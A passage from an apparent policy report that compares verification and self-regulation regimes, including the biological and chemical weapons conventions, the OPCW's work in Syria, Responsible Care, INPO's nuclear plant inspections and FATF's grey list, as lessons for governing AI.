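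Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, alleging that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukraine. The Security Council rejected Russia's proposed investigation, with two countries in favour, three against and ten abstaining. The United States has a veto, so it could have blocked an investigation of itself even if ten or more members had wanted one.

### The verification protocol of 2001

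After the Soviet disclosures, governments tried to add inspections to the biological convention. By 2001 negotiators had a draft protocol of about 200 pages. It would have required each party to declare certain facilities, such as biodefence programmes and high-containment laboratories. A new organisation would have visited some of these at random and could have asked for another visit to clarify a doubtful declaration. If one party accused another of a breach, the organisation could have investigated, subject to a vote by a council of member governments.

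The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat, who could work at an undeclared site or clean a declared one before inspectors arrived. The administration also feared that inspectors would learn secrets about American defences against biological attack, that drug and biotechnology companies would lose confidential information, and that the protocol would weaken controls on the export of sensitive equipment.

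These objections are compatible, although visits too weak to reveal a weapons programme might seem too weak to reveal many secrets. An inspector could learn a great deal about an honest laboratory and nothing about a hidden one, and honest governments would then bear most of the burden. Supporters replied that random visits would still make cheating riskier and more expensive, because a government could no longer put a weapons laboratory in a declared vaccine plant and be sure that no outsider would see it.

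In September 2001 the New York Times reported on secret American biodefence projects. In one, the Central Intelligence Agency had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, without live germs, to learn how it worked. Officials called the work defensive. Critics doubted that the treaty allowed anyone to build such a device for any purpose, and no outside body could settle the question. The episode supports the American fear that inspections would expose secrets, but it also shows why other countries might want to inspect the United States.

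That December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and a conference of the parties broke up without agreement. American opposition was probably enough to stop the protocol, but it may not have been the only obstacle. Russia, China and Iran also had reservations, and the American refusal meant they did not have to decide whether to accept the protocol.

### The talks in 2026

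Governments returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group decides by consensus, so any one of the convention's 189 parties can block the result. Richard Guthrie's *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) describes broad support for the draft but objections from Iran and Russia in recent sessions. The United States questioned the term "legally-binding" in the passages on verification.

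By late August, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft's text, at least informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But no delegation has to stand by an agreed paragraph if the whole report fails. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

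The group's last scheduled session began in Geneva on 7 December. In a message to the meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the treaty offers no way to verify compliance and that artificial intelligence is making biological weapons easier to develop (The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026)). Even if the session succeeded, any new system of inspections would need another negotiation. The draft proposes one body to review science and another to help countries cooperate, but on verification it mostly sets out topics for further discussion.

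### How chemical inspections work

A government that joins the chemical convention has 30 days to declare its weapons and the factories that made them. OPCW inspectors check the declaration on site and seal or tag the stocks. Inspectors also stay at the destruction plant while it operates, count the munitions going in and check that the process can't be reversed.

Inspectors also visit ordinary industrial sites, since many chemicals can be used to make both weapons and everyday products. The treaty lists the chemicals of most concern in three schedules.

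| Type of chemical | Example | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: few or no peaceful uses | Sarin | A country may hold no more than one tonne in total, for purposes such as research and protection |
| Schedule 2: some peaceful uses | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | Declarations above set amounts, and inspections |
| Schedule 3: large-scale industrial uses | Phosgene, used in plastics | Declarations above 30 tonnes a year, with inspections of the larger plants |
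| Many other organic chemicals | Ordinary industrial products | Declarations by large plants, with inspections of a sample |

Suppose a government declares that a plant made 40 tonnes of a Schedule 2 chemical for an ink manufacturer. Inspectors can compare the plant's production records with its deliveries, look at the equipment and take samples. If the records account for only 31 tonnes, the government has to explain the other nine. The OPCW normally plans 241 industrial inspections a year, though it reduced this to 200 in 2024 and 2025. Countries have declared thousands of plants, so most are not inspected in any given year.

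### The destruction of declared stocks

On 7 July 2023, workers in Kentucky destroyed the last munition in the declared American stockpile. The OPCW (2023) announced that, since 1997, it had verified the destruction of all 72,304.34 tonnes of chemical weapons its members had declared. Eight countries had declared stocks, according to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Russia and the United States held about 94% of the total.

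| Country | Declared stock, approximately | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 40,000 tonnes | September 2017 |
| United States | 28,000 tonnes | July 2023 |
| Syria | 1,300 tonnes | January 2016 |
| India | 1,000 tonnes | 2009 |
| Albania | 16 tonnes | 2007 |
| Iraq, Libya and South Korea | Roughly 2,000 tonnes in total | Between 2008 and 2018 |

The Chemical Weapons Convention required countries to destroy their chemical weapons by April 2007 and allowed one extension of up to five years. The two largest possessors both missed the extended deadline, Russia by more than five years and the United States by more than 11. Destruction was expensive and dangerous, Russia needed foreign money, and American communities near the plants objected to incineration. In 2011 the other parties demanded regular progress reports and a completion date from each late country instead of penalising it.

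The delays were breaches, but inspectors could say how much of each declared stock remained, so the United States could not pretend to be finished. Both countries kept paying for destruction until it was complete. A precise deadline and inspectors who could confirm the tonnage seem to have kept up the pressure without any formal penalty.

### What Syria did not declare

Inspectors were much less successful with weapons that a government did not declare. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed roughly 1,400 people. AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) attributes the decision to pressure from Russia and the United States and to the threat of Western airstrikes. Syria said it had chemical weapons at 26 locations (Associated Press, 2026). In January 2016, about a year and a half after the original deadline, the OPCW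 said contractors had destroyed all the declared weapons (The New Arab's *Syria's chemical weapon stash '100 percent destroyed'*).

That statement was true only of the declared stock. Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017, at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW blamed the government for Khan Shaykhun, and Russia then vetoed an extension of their mandate. In 2018 OPCW members voted, over Russian objections, to let the organisation identify attackers itself. Its new team attributed the Ltamenah attacks to the Syrian air force in 2020, and a year later the members suspended Syria's voting rights. Bashar al-Assad's government still did not reveal its remaining weapons.

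Syria's undeclared chemical weapons came to light after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In August 2025, chemical weapons experts from his former government told the new authorities and inspectors about one undeclared site (OPCW, 2026). In May 2026, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites, along with thousands of pages of documents. Some of the bombs match those used in the 2017 attacks (Arab News, *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*), and the rockets included the type used at Ghouta (UN Geneva, 2026).

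In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in Syria, which Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026) called the first verified destruction of chemical munitions there since 2014. More may remain, since a UN official told the Security Council in March that information pointed to over 100 other sites (Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026)).

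Syria's case resembles the Soviet one more than the scores suggest. In both countries, people from inside the programme revealed what the government had hidden, and outsiders got proper access only when the government cooperated. Still, the OPCW did two things that the biological convention could not: it removed 1,300 tonnes of weapons during a civil war, and it kept publicly questioning Syria's declaration while Assad was still in power.

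### Poisonings with nerve agents

Small amounts of a nerve agent are even harder for inspectors to find. In March 2018, about five months after the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stock, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with Novichok, a nerve agent of Soviet origin. They survived, but a British woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after handling a discarded bottle of the poison. Doctors in Germany found a similar agent in the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020.

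OPCW teams confirmed which chemicals were involved in both cases but did not say who had used them. Britain blamed Russia for the Salisbury attack on the basis of police work and intelligence, and Russia denied responsibility for both poisonings. The treaty's lists did not include Novichok agents in 2018. Using one as a weapon was already illegal, but members added the family to Schedule 1 the following year, the first such addition since the treaty took effect.

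In February 2026 five European countries accused Russia of killing Navalny in prison in 2024 with another lethal chemical (FDD's *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*). In July Britain sanctioned seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over the Novichok attack and Navalny's death (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026)). Governments, not the OPCW, imposed the main penalties in these cases.

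### The challenge inspection that nobody has requested

Under the chemical convention, any party that suspects hidden weapons can demand an inspection of any place in another party's territory, declared or not, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The OPCW's governing council can stop a request it considers frivolous or abusive only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The accused government may cover sensitive equipment and limit access to some rooms, but it must try to address the concern in other ways.

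No government had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members have instead asked for improvised missions to countries including Syria, Britain, Germany and Malaysia. In Malaysia, attackers had killed the half-brother of North Korea's leader with the nerve agent VX.

Several factors probably discourage governments from requesting challenge inspections. An accuser may have to reveal how it learned of a site, and the accused may retaliate with its own request. The host can also keep inspectors out of the site for more than four days after they land, which may be long enough to move a small stock of weapons. If inspectors then find nothing, the suspect looks innocent. The threat of a challenge could still deter some governments, but this effect is hard to measure because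 no government has carried out the threat.

The OPCW also warns that it might struggle to respond quickly. The treaty obliges members to give inspectors visas lasting at least two years, name the airports or other entry points inspectors will use, and tell them which radio frequencies they may use. By May 2025, only 75% of members met the visa rule, had promised to meet it, or required no visa. Fifty-one members had named no entry point, and 107 had provided no record of frequencies. These duties are binding, precise and very easy to fulfil, but many governments neglect them because they face no consequences for doing so.

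### Whether the weapons were worth keeping

The tonnage destroyed is weaker evidence of the treaty's effect if governments wanted to get rid of chemical weapons anyway. Gas is unreliable in changing wind, and trained troops with masks and suits can survive it. Countries with nuclear weapons also had a stronger deterrent. The United States ordered the destruction of most of its old chemical stocks in 1985, eight years before the treaty opened for signature, and agreed with the Soviet Union in 1990 on deep cuts by both countries.

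This explains much of the American and Russian record, which makes up most of the 72,304 tonnes, but it explains less well why the two countries destroyed the last of their stockpiles. The 1985 law accompanied plans for a new generation of chemical weapons, and the 1990 agreement would have let each side keep 5,000 tonnes. The convention allowed them none and let outsiders confirm it. India is better evidence of the treaty's effect, because it had denied having chemical weapons and then declared about 1,000 tonnes after joining.

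Low military value also can't explain why some governments kept using these weapons. Iraq used gas against Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s, and Assad used it against Syrian towns whose residents had no protection. The weapons apparently mattered most to governments attacking people without masks, and the treaty's worst failure was in Syria.

A similar argument applies to biological weapons. President Richard Nixon gave up the American programme in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because such weapons were slow and unpredictable. The Soviet Union evidently disagreed, since it spent heavily on them for two decades afterwards. CBW Events credits the convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. That may be right, but without inspections outsiders can't be sure how many governments have complied, let alone why.

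### Whether biology is harder to check

Any credit given to inspectors for the chemical convention's record has to allow for the fact that chemical weapons are easier to detect than biological ones. An army needs tonnes of nerve gas to use it in battle, and buying, storing and disposing of chemicals on that scale leaves traces. Microbes multiply, so a government could destroy all its stock except one vial in a freezer and grow a new supply within weeks. Fermenters that brew vaccines can also brew weapons, and workers can sterilise them before an inspection. Inspectors who checked declared tonnages would therefore learn much less about biological weapons. Proposals for AI treaties face a similar problem, since a thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original.

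Inspection is still useful despite this difference, because large biological programmes need staff, animals, test ranges and unusual equipment. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. Iraq could not account for the nutrients. In July 1995 it admitted producing germ agents in bulk but denied putting them into weapons. It withdrew that denial only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected the following month. The inspectors had far stronger powers than the 2001 protocol would have granted, because the Security Council had imposed the inspections on a defeated country under sanctions.

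Inspectors with similar powers might well have detected the Soviet programme, which was even larger. They would be much less likely to detect a small team working in a few rooms, and new technology makes it easier for a team of that size to run a dangerous programme.

The chemical convention is also more precise than the biological one and delegates more authority, so comparing the two can't show whether precision or delegation mattered more. Politics changed between the treaties as well. Governments completed the chemical convention just after the Cold War, when Moscow had become willing to accept foreign inspectors. It was not willing in 1972, and the Soviet Union probably would not have signed a biological convention that required them.

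## Self-regulation in the chemical and nuclear power industries

Companies sometimes accept inspectors when no treaty or law requires them to. After the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect and rate one another's nuclear plants. American chemical companies also promised to police themselves after a 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Their scheme, Responsible Care, required no outside checks until 2005.

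### What Responsible Care asked of its members

The US chemical industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted the Responsible Care code in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Jennifer Nash, who has studied such codes, observes that trade associations impose them only in industries the public distrusts.

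*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes a scheme with ten general principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered what companies should organise but did not set results for them to achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices.

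Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the scheme, but had expelled none by the time King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limits how far competitors can punish one another.

### Pollution and accidents among members

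King and Lenox compared members with the rest of the industry from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that plants must report to the federal government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size and type, and scored each company by how far its plants' emissions were above or below that level.

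Dirtier companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, and members then improved their scores more slowly than non-members. The yearly gap was small, about a ninth of a standard deviation, but the change over time was larger. After Responsible Care began, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by only about two. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade.

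King and Lenox suggest that membership may have worked as a "smoke screen" by making good and bad companies look alike and leaving activists to concentrate on non-members. But the effect of membership on scores was no longer statistically significant in a model that allowed for fixed differences between companies. That model relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. They therefore found no evidence that Responsible Care reduced members' pollution, and only weak evidence that it made matters worse.

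The effect of Responsible Care is hard to measure, mainly because companies chose whether to join. If companies with hard-to-clean plants joined to get help, the scheme would look less effective than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this by predicting membership from facts that should not directly affect the plant in question. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, illustrates the method with Dow Chemical. If officials in New Jersey press Dow to clean up a plant there, Dow has more reason to join Responsible Care, but the pressure should not directly change what its plant in Louisiana emits.

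The study found that members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants of non-members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so membership offset nearly four years of that decline. The method could mislead if Dow responded to the pressure by moving dirty production from New Jersey to Louisiana, which would make membership look harmful, or if it applied in Louisiana what it had learned in New Jersey, which would make membership look better than it was.

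Accidents show the opposite pattern. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69%. Matching members' plants with similar ones instead gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both estimates cover the years before certification.

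A plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Companies therefore had a selfish reason to follow good advice about accidents. King and Lenox similarly write that an association can spread good practices among its members if those practices also benefit the companies that adopt them. The result on accidents is more relevant to catastrophic risk, but it depends on companies bearing much of the damage themselves.

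### Certification from 2005

In October 2002, the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* quoted a Responsible Care executive as saying that a "modernized management system" had replaced the old codes. From 2005, outside auditors had to certify each member's system. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King wrote that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care.

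Accredited auditors visit a company's headquarters and some of its plants, and the company must renew its certificate every three years. The company hires its own auditor, as under the 2026 White House accord.

Researchers measured the effect of certification by comparing how members and non-members changed after 2005, so an equal reduction in both groups would not count as an effect. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents.

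| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 plants, 1987–96 | Members improved no faster than non-members, and possibly more slowly |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 plants, 1988–2001 | Membership raised pollution by 15.9% |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | Membership prevented 0.66 to 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year |
| Vidovic and colleagues | 821 plants, 1996–2010 | Certification had no discernible effect on emissions |
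| Li and colleagues | 1,136 plants, 1996–2010 | Certification had no significant effect on accidents |

These studies could have missed a small benefit. Members also knew by 2002 that auditors were coming, so some may have improved early, which would make the change after 2005 look smaller. But the most likely explanation for their results is that auditors check whether a company has a system for setting and pursuing goals, not whether its emissions are low. A plant that aims to cut its solvent emissions from 100 tonnes to 99, and carefully documents how it met that goal, can pass the audit even if a competitor with the same equipment emits 50.

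The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits and that members have cut sulphur oxide emissions by 45% since 2017. Their emissions of hazardous air pollutants rose by 2%, while the number of facilities reporting them rose by 14%. The figures cover only members, so they don't show what would have happened without Responsible Care.

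### How INPO inspects a nuclear plant

The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island told the nuclear industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". The industry founded INPO two months later, in December 1979. Every American company that operates a nuclear power plant has belonged to it since.

INPO and its members write the standards together. *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that INPO has no legal authority over its members, but that its standards are broader and more demanding than the legal minimum. They cover areas including operations, maintenance, engineering and training, but many describe good performance in general terms that inspectors have to interpret.

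*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspected nuclear plants at the time. Teams of about 20 people inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third of each team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were employees of other power companies who joined for a single inspection. INPO matched industry salaries so that it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

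The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant and two weeks on site. It watched people at work and tested the control-room crew in a simulator. Writing and reviewing the report took up to two more weeks. The plant then had to say how it would fix each problem, and the next team checked whether it had.

INPO also grades each plant from 1 (the best) to 5, and a grade of 5 means that the plant's margin of safety has shrunk substantially. *Changing Business as Usual* reports that about 40% of plants received a 1, another 40–50% a 2, and 10–15% a 3 or 4. INPO last gave a 5 in the late 1980s.

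### Who used the ratings

A bad grade puts pressure on a chief executive because the other chief executives see it. Once a year, INPO's president gathers the chief executives of all member companies in a private room and shows them the grade for every site. An executive whose plant received a 4 must explain it on the spot. One chief executive said this gets "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer". At dinner, INPO publicly congratulates only the plants with a 1.

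As with oil tankers, much of the pressure to follow the rules comes from the insurer. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's mutual insurer, also sees the grades and charges better plants lower premiums. A company that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and would risk losing its cover. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) states that INPO can suspend a member that refuses to improve, which would make insurance harder to get, but has never needed to.

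The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can close a plant. INPO meets with the NRC four times a year and notifies it if a plant has serious problems. The most important case was Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. In December 1984, INPO inspectors began reporting pervasive problems there, including workers asleep on the job. When the owner, Philadelphia Electric, responded poorly, INPO sent more inspectors and increasingly critical letters.

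The NRC ordered the plant to shut down in 1987. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. *Changing Business as Usual* presents the case as the moment the industry learned that INPO had "a great deal of clout". But private pressure can be slow, since the plant ran for more than two years after INPO's first warning.

### Safer plants, and who deserves the credit

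INPO's 2007 report compares a typical plant in the early 1980s with the industry a quarter of a century later.

| Indicator | Early 1980s | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity produced, as a share of the maximum possible | 63% | Above 91% |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns per plant each year | Six | None at most plants |
| Workers' collective radiation dose | High | About one-seventh of the 1980s level |
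| Rate of industrial accidents among staff | High | About one-seventh of the 1980s level |

These are large improvements, but they measure how well plants run from day to day, not the risk of a catastrophe. The absence of another meltdown is also weak evidence that safety improved. If each of 100 reactors had a 1 in 10,000 chance of melting down in any year, the chance of no meltdown over 28 years would be about 75%, even if safety never improved.

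It is also hard to say how much INPO contributed. The NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so government and industry oversight became stricter at the same time. Plant owners also had a commercial reason to improve, because an emergency shutdown stops them from selling electricity. Every company joined INPO from the start, so there are no non-members to compare with members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this problem affects most self-regulation in concentrated industries.

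Joseph Rees studied the scheme closely in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) and, according to King and Lenox, considered INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. Peach Bottom supports his view, because INPO's inspectors raised the alarm and its criticism helped to remove the managers. INPO probably did make plants safer, but nobody can reliably measure how much of the improvement it caused.

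The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's self-regulatory body, has missed serious dangers. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. INPO and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had both inspected the plant for years but did not catch the damage in time. INPO blamed failings in the plant's safety culture and recommended changes that every American nuclear plant then made.

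### The criticism that INPO keeps its findings secret

The public cannot see INPO's grades or its reports on individual plants. When an anti-nuclear group tried to obtain some INPO reports from the NRC, a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them. The ruling covers commercial information that a company gives the government voluntarily and would not normally publish (ELR, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*, 1992).

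The following year the group, a project of the consumer organisation Public Citizen, obtained confidential INPO reports by other means. Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections* reports that the group reviewed 56 of them alongside the NRC's public assessments of the same plants. The NRC's assessments mentioned fewer than half of the shortcomings that INPO had found, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*.

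This doesn't prove that the NRC was hiding violations, because INPO's standards go beyond what the law requires and a plant can fall short of them without breaking the law. But people living near a plant might reasonably want to know about rusted components or unrealistic emergency drills, even if neither broke a federal rule. GAO also found that the NRC sometimes issued no public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry privately.

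INPO's defenders argue that people are more honest when its reports stay secret. The reports draw on comments from plant workers, who might say less if their words could end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Companies also lend inspectors and share their mistakes on the understanding that nobody will use the information against them. Executives would have more reason to fight a harsh grade if it were public.

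That argument is reasonable, but it means the public has to trust INPO's judgment. Power companies fund INPO, and their executives make up most of its board. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned INPO's impartiality and criticised some of its inspections as not rigorous enough. Outsiders can observe emergency shutdowns and accidents, but they can't check whether a plant deserved its INPO rating.

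### Scoring the two schemes

| Scheme | Score | Who checks | What a poor performer risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before certification | low, medium, low | The company itself | Embarrassment, and in theory expulsion |
| Responsible Care with certification | low, medium, medium | An auditor that the company hires | Loss of its certificate, and in theory expulsion |
| INPO | medium, medium, medium | Inspectors from INPO and other power companies | Pressure from other chief executives, higher premiums and action by the NRC |

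Responsible Care's ten principles would score low on precision by themselves. The codes raise the score to medium because they required particular functions and staff, though each company still chose its own targets. With certification, delegation scores a weak medium, since outsiders can learn whether a company has a certificate but not what the auditor found.

INPO scores medium on obligation because federal rules require plant owners to carry insurance for accident cleanup, and the insurer expects them to belong to INPO. Its medium score on delegation is debatable because it can't publish its findings. However, it can show a plant's grade to the other chief executives and the insurer, or warn the NRC, even if the plant's owner objects.

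INPO's precision score is no higher than Responsible Care's, although INPO's standards have a reputation for detail. INPO avoids checklists because it doesn't want plants to tick boxes instead of thinking about safety. Broad wording can work, as it does in the Sherman Act, if someone other than the regulated company decides what it means. INPO's inspectors turn their judgment into a single number, which executives and insurers can easily act on.

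The scores make certified Responsible Care and INPO look more alike than they are, because both programs' reviews count as third-party checks. A certification auditor asks whether a company has a system for managing risks, while an INPO team watches operators deal with a simulated emergency.

### Conditions that helped the nuclear scheme

King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, attribute INPO's success partly to its small membership. By 2010 only 26 companies ran all US nuclear plants, so their chief executives could all meet in one room and no company could escape the others' notice. By contrast, about 1,500 companies made chemicals in the United States, and only around a tenth belonged to Responsible Care.

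Both industries had a shared reputation to protect, so this alone can't explain why the nuclear scheme did better. But nuclear companies had more to lose from one another's accidents than chemical companies did. Each needed a federal licence, and another meltdown anywhere might have turned the public and government against them all. King and Lenox also point out that a trade association can protect its members' reputation by improving public relations instead of reducing pollution.

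Nuclear companies also competed little when they founded INPO. Most sold electricity in their own territories at regulated prices, so a company lost nothing by helping another to run a safer plant. The Deepwater Horizon commission doubted that oil companies could copy INPO exactly, because they use more varied technology and guard it from competitors. Direct competition would be a similar obstacle for an AI industry standards body. INPO's members kept sharing safety information after parts of the electricity market opened to competition, which suggests that low competition matters more for starting such a scheme than for keeping it going, although leaving INPO had become expensive by then.

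Finally, the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", backed INPO. A company that ignored INPO's private criticism risked a public shutdown order from the NRC. Chemical companies also had a federal regulator, the Environmental Protection Agency, which could punish illegal pollution. But under the original Responsible Care scheme, they sent their self-assessments to the trade association, so a company that neglected its promises had little reason to expect the agency to intervene.

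## The anti-money-laundering standards of the Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) tells governments how to fight money laundering, which means disguising the proceeds of crime as honest income. The G7 group of rich countries created FATF in 1989, and its members added terrorist financing to its work after the attacks of September 2001. It has about 40 members, no founding treaty and no power to fine anyone. It also has no equivalent of the federal regulator that INPO could rely on, which had the power to close a plant.

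The 40 recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) are detailed but not legally binding, and officials from other countries grade each government against them. Nearly every country has rewritten its laws to match them. FATF is therefore a good test of whether a commitment has to be legally binding to change behaviour.

### From recommendation to listing

One recommendation is that banks verify who their customers are, understand their business and examine risky customers more closely. Governments write this into national law, their regulators fine banks that ignore it, and FATF checks the governments' compliance.

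| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Standard | FATF's members agree on the recommendations. Most other countries accept them through regional bodies. |
| Mutual evaluation | Experts from other governments study a country's laws, then visit it. |
| Rating | FATF's members debate the experts' report and publish the grades. |
| Follow-up | The country has three years to fix its main faults. |
| Listing | FATF publicly names a country that has done too little and agrees an action plan with it. |
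| Market reaction | Foreign banks may check the country's payments more closely, charge more or leave. |
| Removal | Assessors visit again to confirm that the reforms have begun and are continuing. |

The three-year limit comes from procedures that FATF (2022) adopted for its current round of evaluations, which runs on a six-year cycle.

Evaluators grade each country on technical compliance, which means having the right laws and institutions, and on effectiveness, which means getting results from them (FATF, 2024). If a country makes it a crime to fund a terrorist group, its technical grade can rise at the next review, but its effectiveness grade should rise only if the police find and prosecute people who break the new law.

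FATF keeps two lists. The grey list names countries that have promised to fix their shortcomings, and the blacklist names Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea and to have banks apply extra checks to dealings with Myanmar, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

Bulgaria's time on the grey list was typical. In October 2023, Bulgaria agreed to an action plan that included keeping its register of company owners accurate and investigating high-level corruption. In June 2026, FATF judged the plan substantially complete and called for a visit. On 30 October, it removed Bulgaria and three other countries from the list but put Vietnam on notice for slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*).

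Grey-listing doesn't require banks to do anything. In its June statement, FATF (2026) wrote that it "does not call for the application of enhanced due diligence measures" to grey-listed countries. Banks may react anyway, because their own regulators punish them for handling illicit money. The US Treasury also tells American banks to consider FATF's position on listed countries when they review their procedures.

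### Laws against terrorist financing after 2010

In September 2001 a binding UN Security Council resolution required every state to make terrorist financing a crime. Many of the resulting laws had large gaps. The number of countries with strong laws rose from about 20 in 2009 to more than 100 in 2015.

The political scientist Julia Morse explains this jump in her book *The Bankers' Blacklist*. In February 2010 FATF published the first list under a new process with a fixed threshold. A country with enough failing grades automatically became eligible for listing. It then had time to improve, and FATF listed it if it did too little. Banks had needed a simple way to judge which countries were risky, and the list was precise enough to feed into their risk models.

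Morse compared countries that FATF listed with countries it never listed. In 2009, none of the first group had a strong law on terrorist financing, while about 20% of the second group did. Within 60 months of listing, the probability that a country had a strong law was close to 100%, compared with about 25% for an unlisted country over the same period.

She also reports that listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt such a law. This presumably compares how quickly the two groups adopted one. If 25% of unlisted countries adopt a law within 60 months, 75% remain without one. At eight times that rate, only about 10% of listed countries would remain without one (0.75 to the eighth power).

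Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, describes a mechanism called market enforcement, in which banks and investors move money away from listed countries and people who lose business then press their government to comply. In the Philippines, foreign bank lending fell sharply after FATF threatened a harsher listing, and remittance companies lobbied for a new law. Countries where cross-border banking mattered most acted fastest.

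Turkey is a less clear case because its government was responding to more than the markets. Turkey is a FATF member, and it changed its law only after the other members threatened to suspend it.

FATF listed the countries with the weakest rules and told each one what to fix, so they had more room to improve and clearer instructions than the rest. Some also received technical help. But the same countries had done little during more than eight years under a binding UN order, and nearly all of them acted within five years of being listed. That is hard to explain unless the listing caused much of the change. The UN order may still have helped, because a government could hardly object to passing a law it was already obliged to pass.

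### Whether listing drives money away

Researchers disagree about how much money a listed country loses. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, summarise earlier studies by Kudrle, by Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro, by Collin, Cook and Soramaki, and by Morse, and add their own. The most recent estimate comes from Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*

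| Study | Sample | Estimated effect of listing |
|---|---|---|
| Kudrle | 38 tax havens, 2000–07 | Little systematic effect on bank flows |
| Balakina and colleagues | 126 countries, 2000–15 | No significant effect on bank inflows |
| Collin and colleagues | International payment messages, 2004–14 | 7–10% fewer payments received, no consistent change in payments sent |
| Morse | 39 countries, 2010–15 | Bank inflows down 15–16% |
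| Kida and Paetzold | 89 mostly emerging and developing countries, 2000–17 | Capital inflows down by 7.6% of GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | Banking, capital-flow and currency data | Inflows down by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

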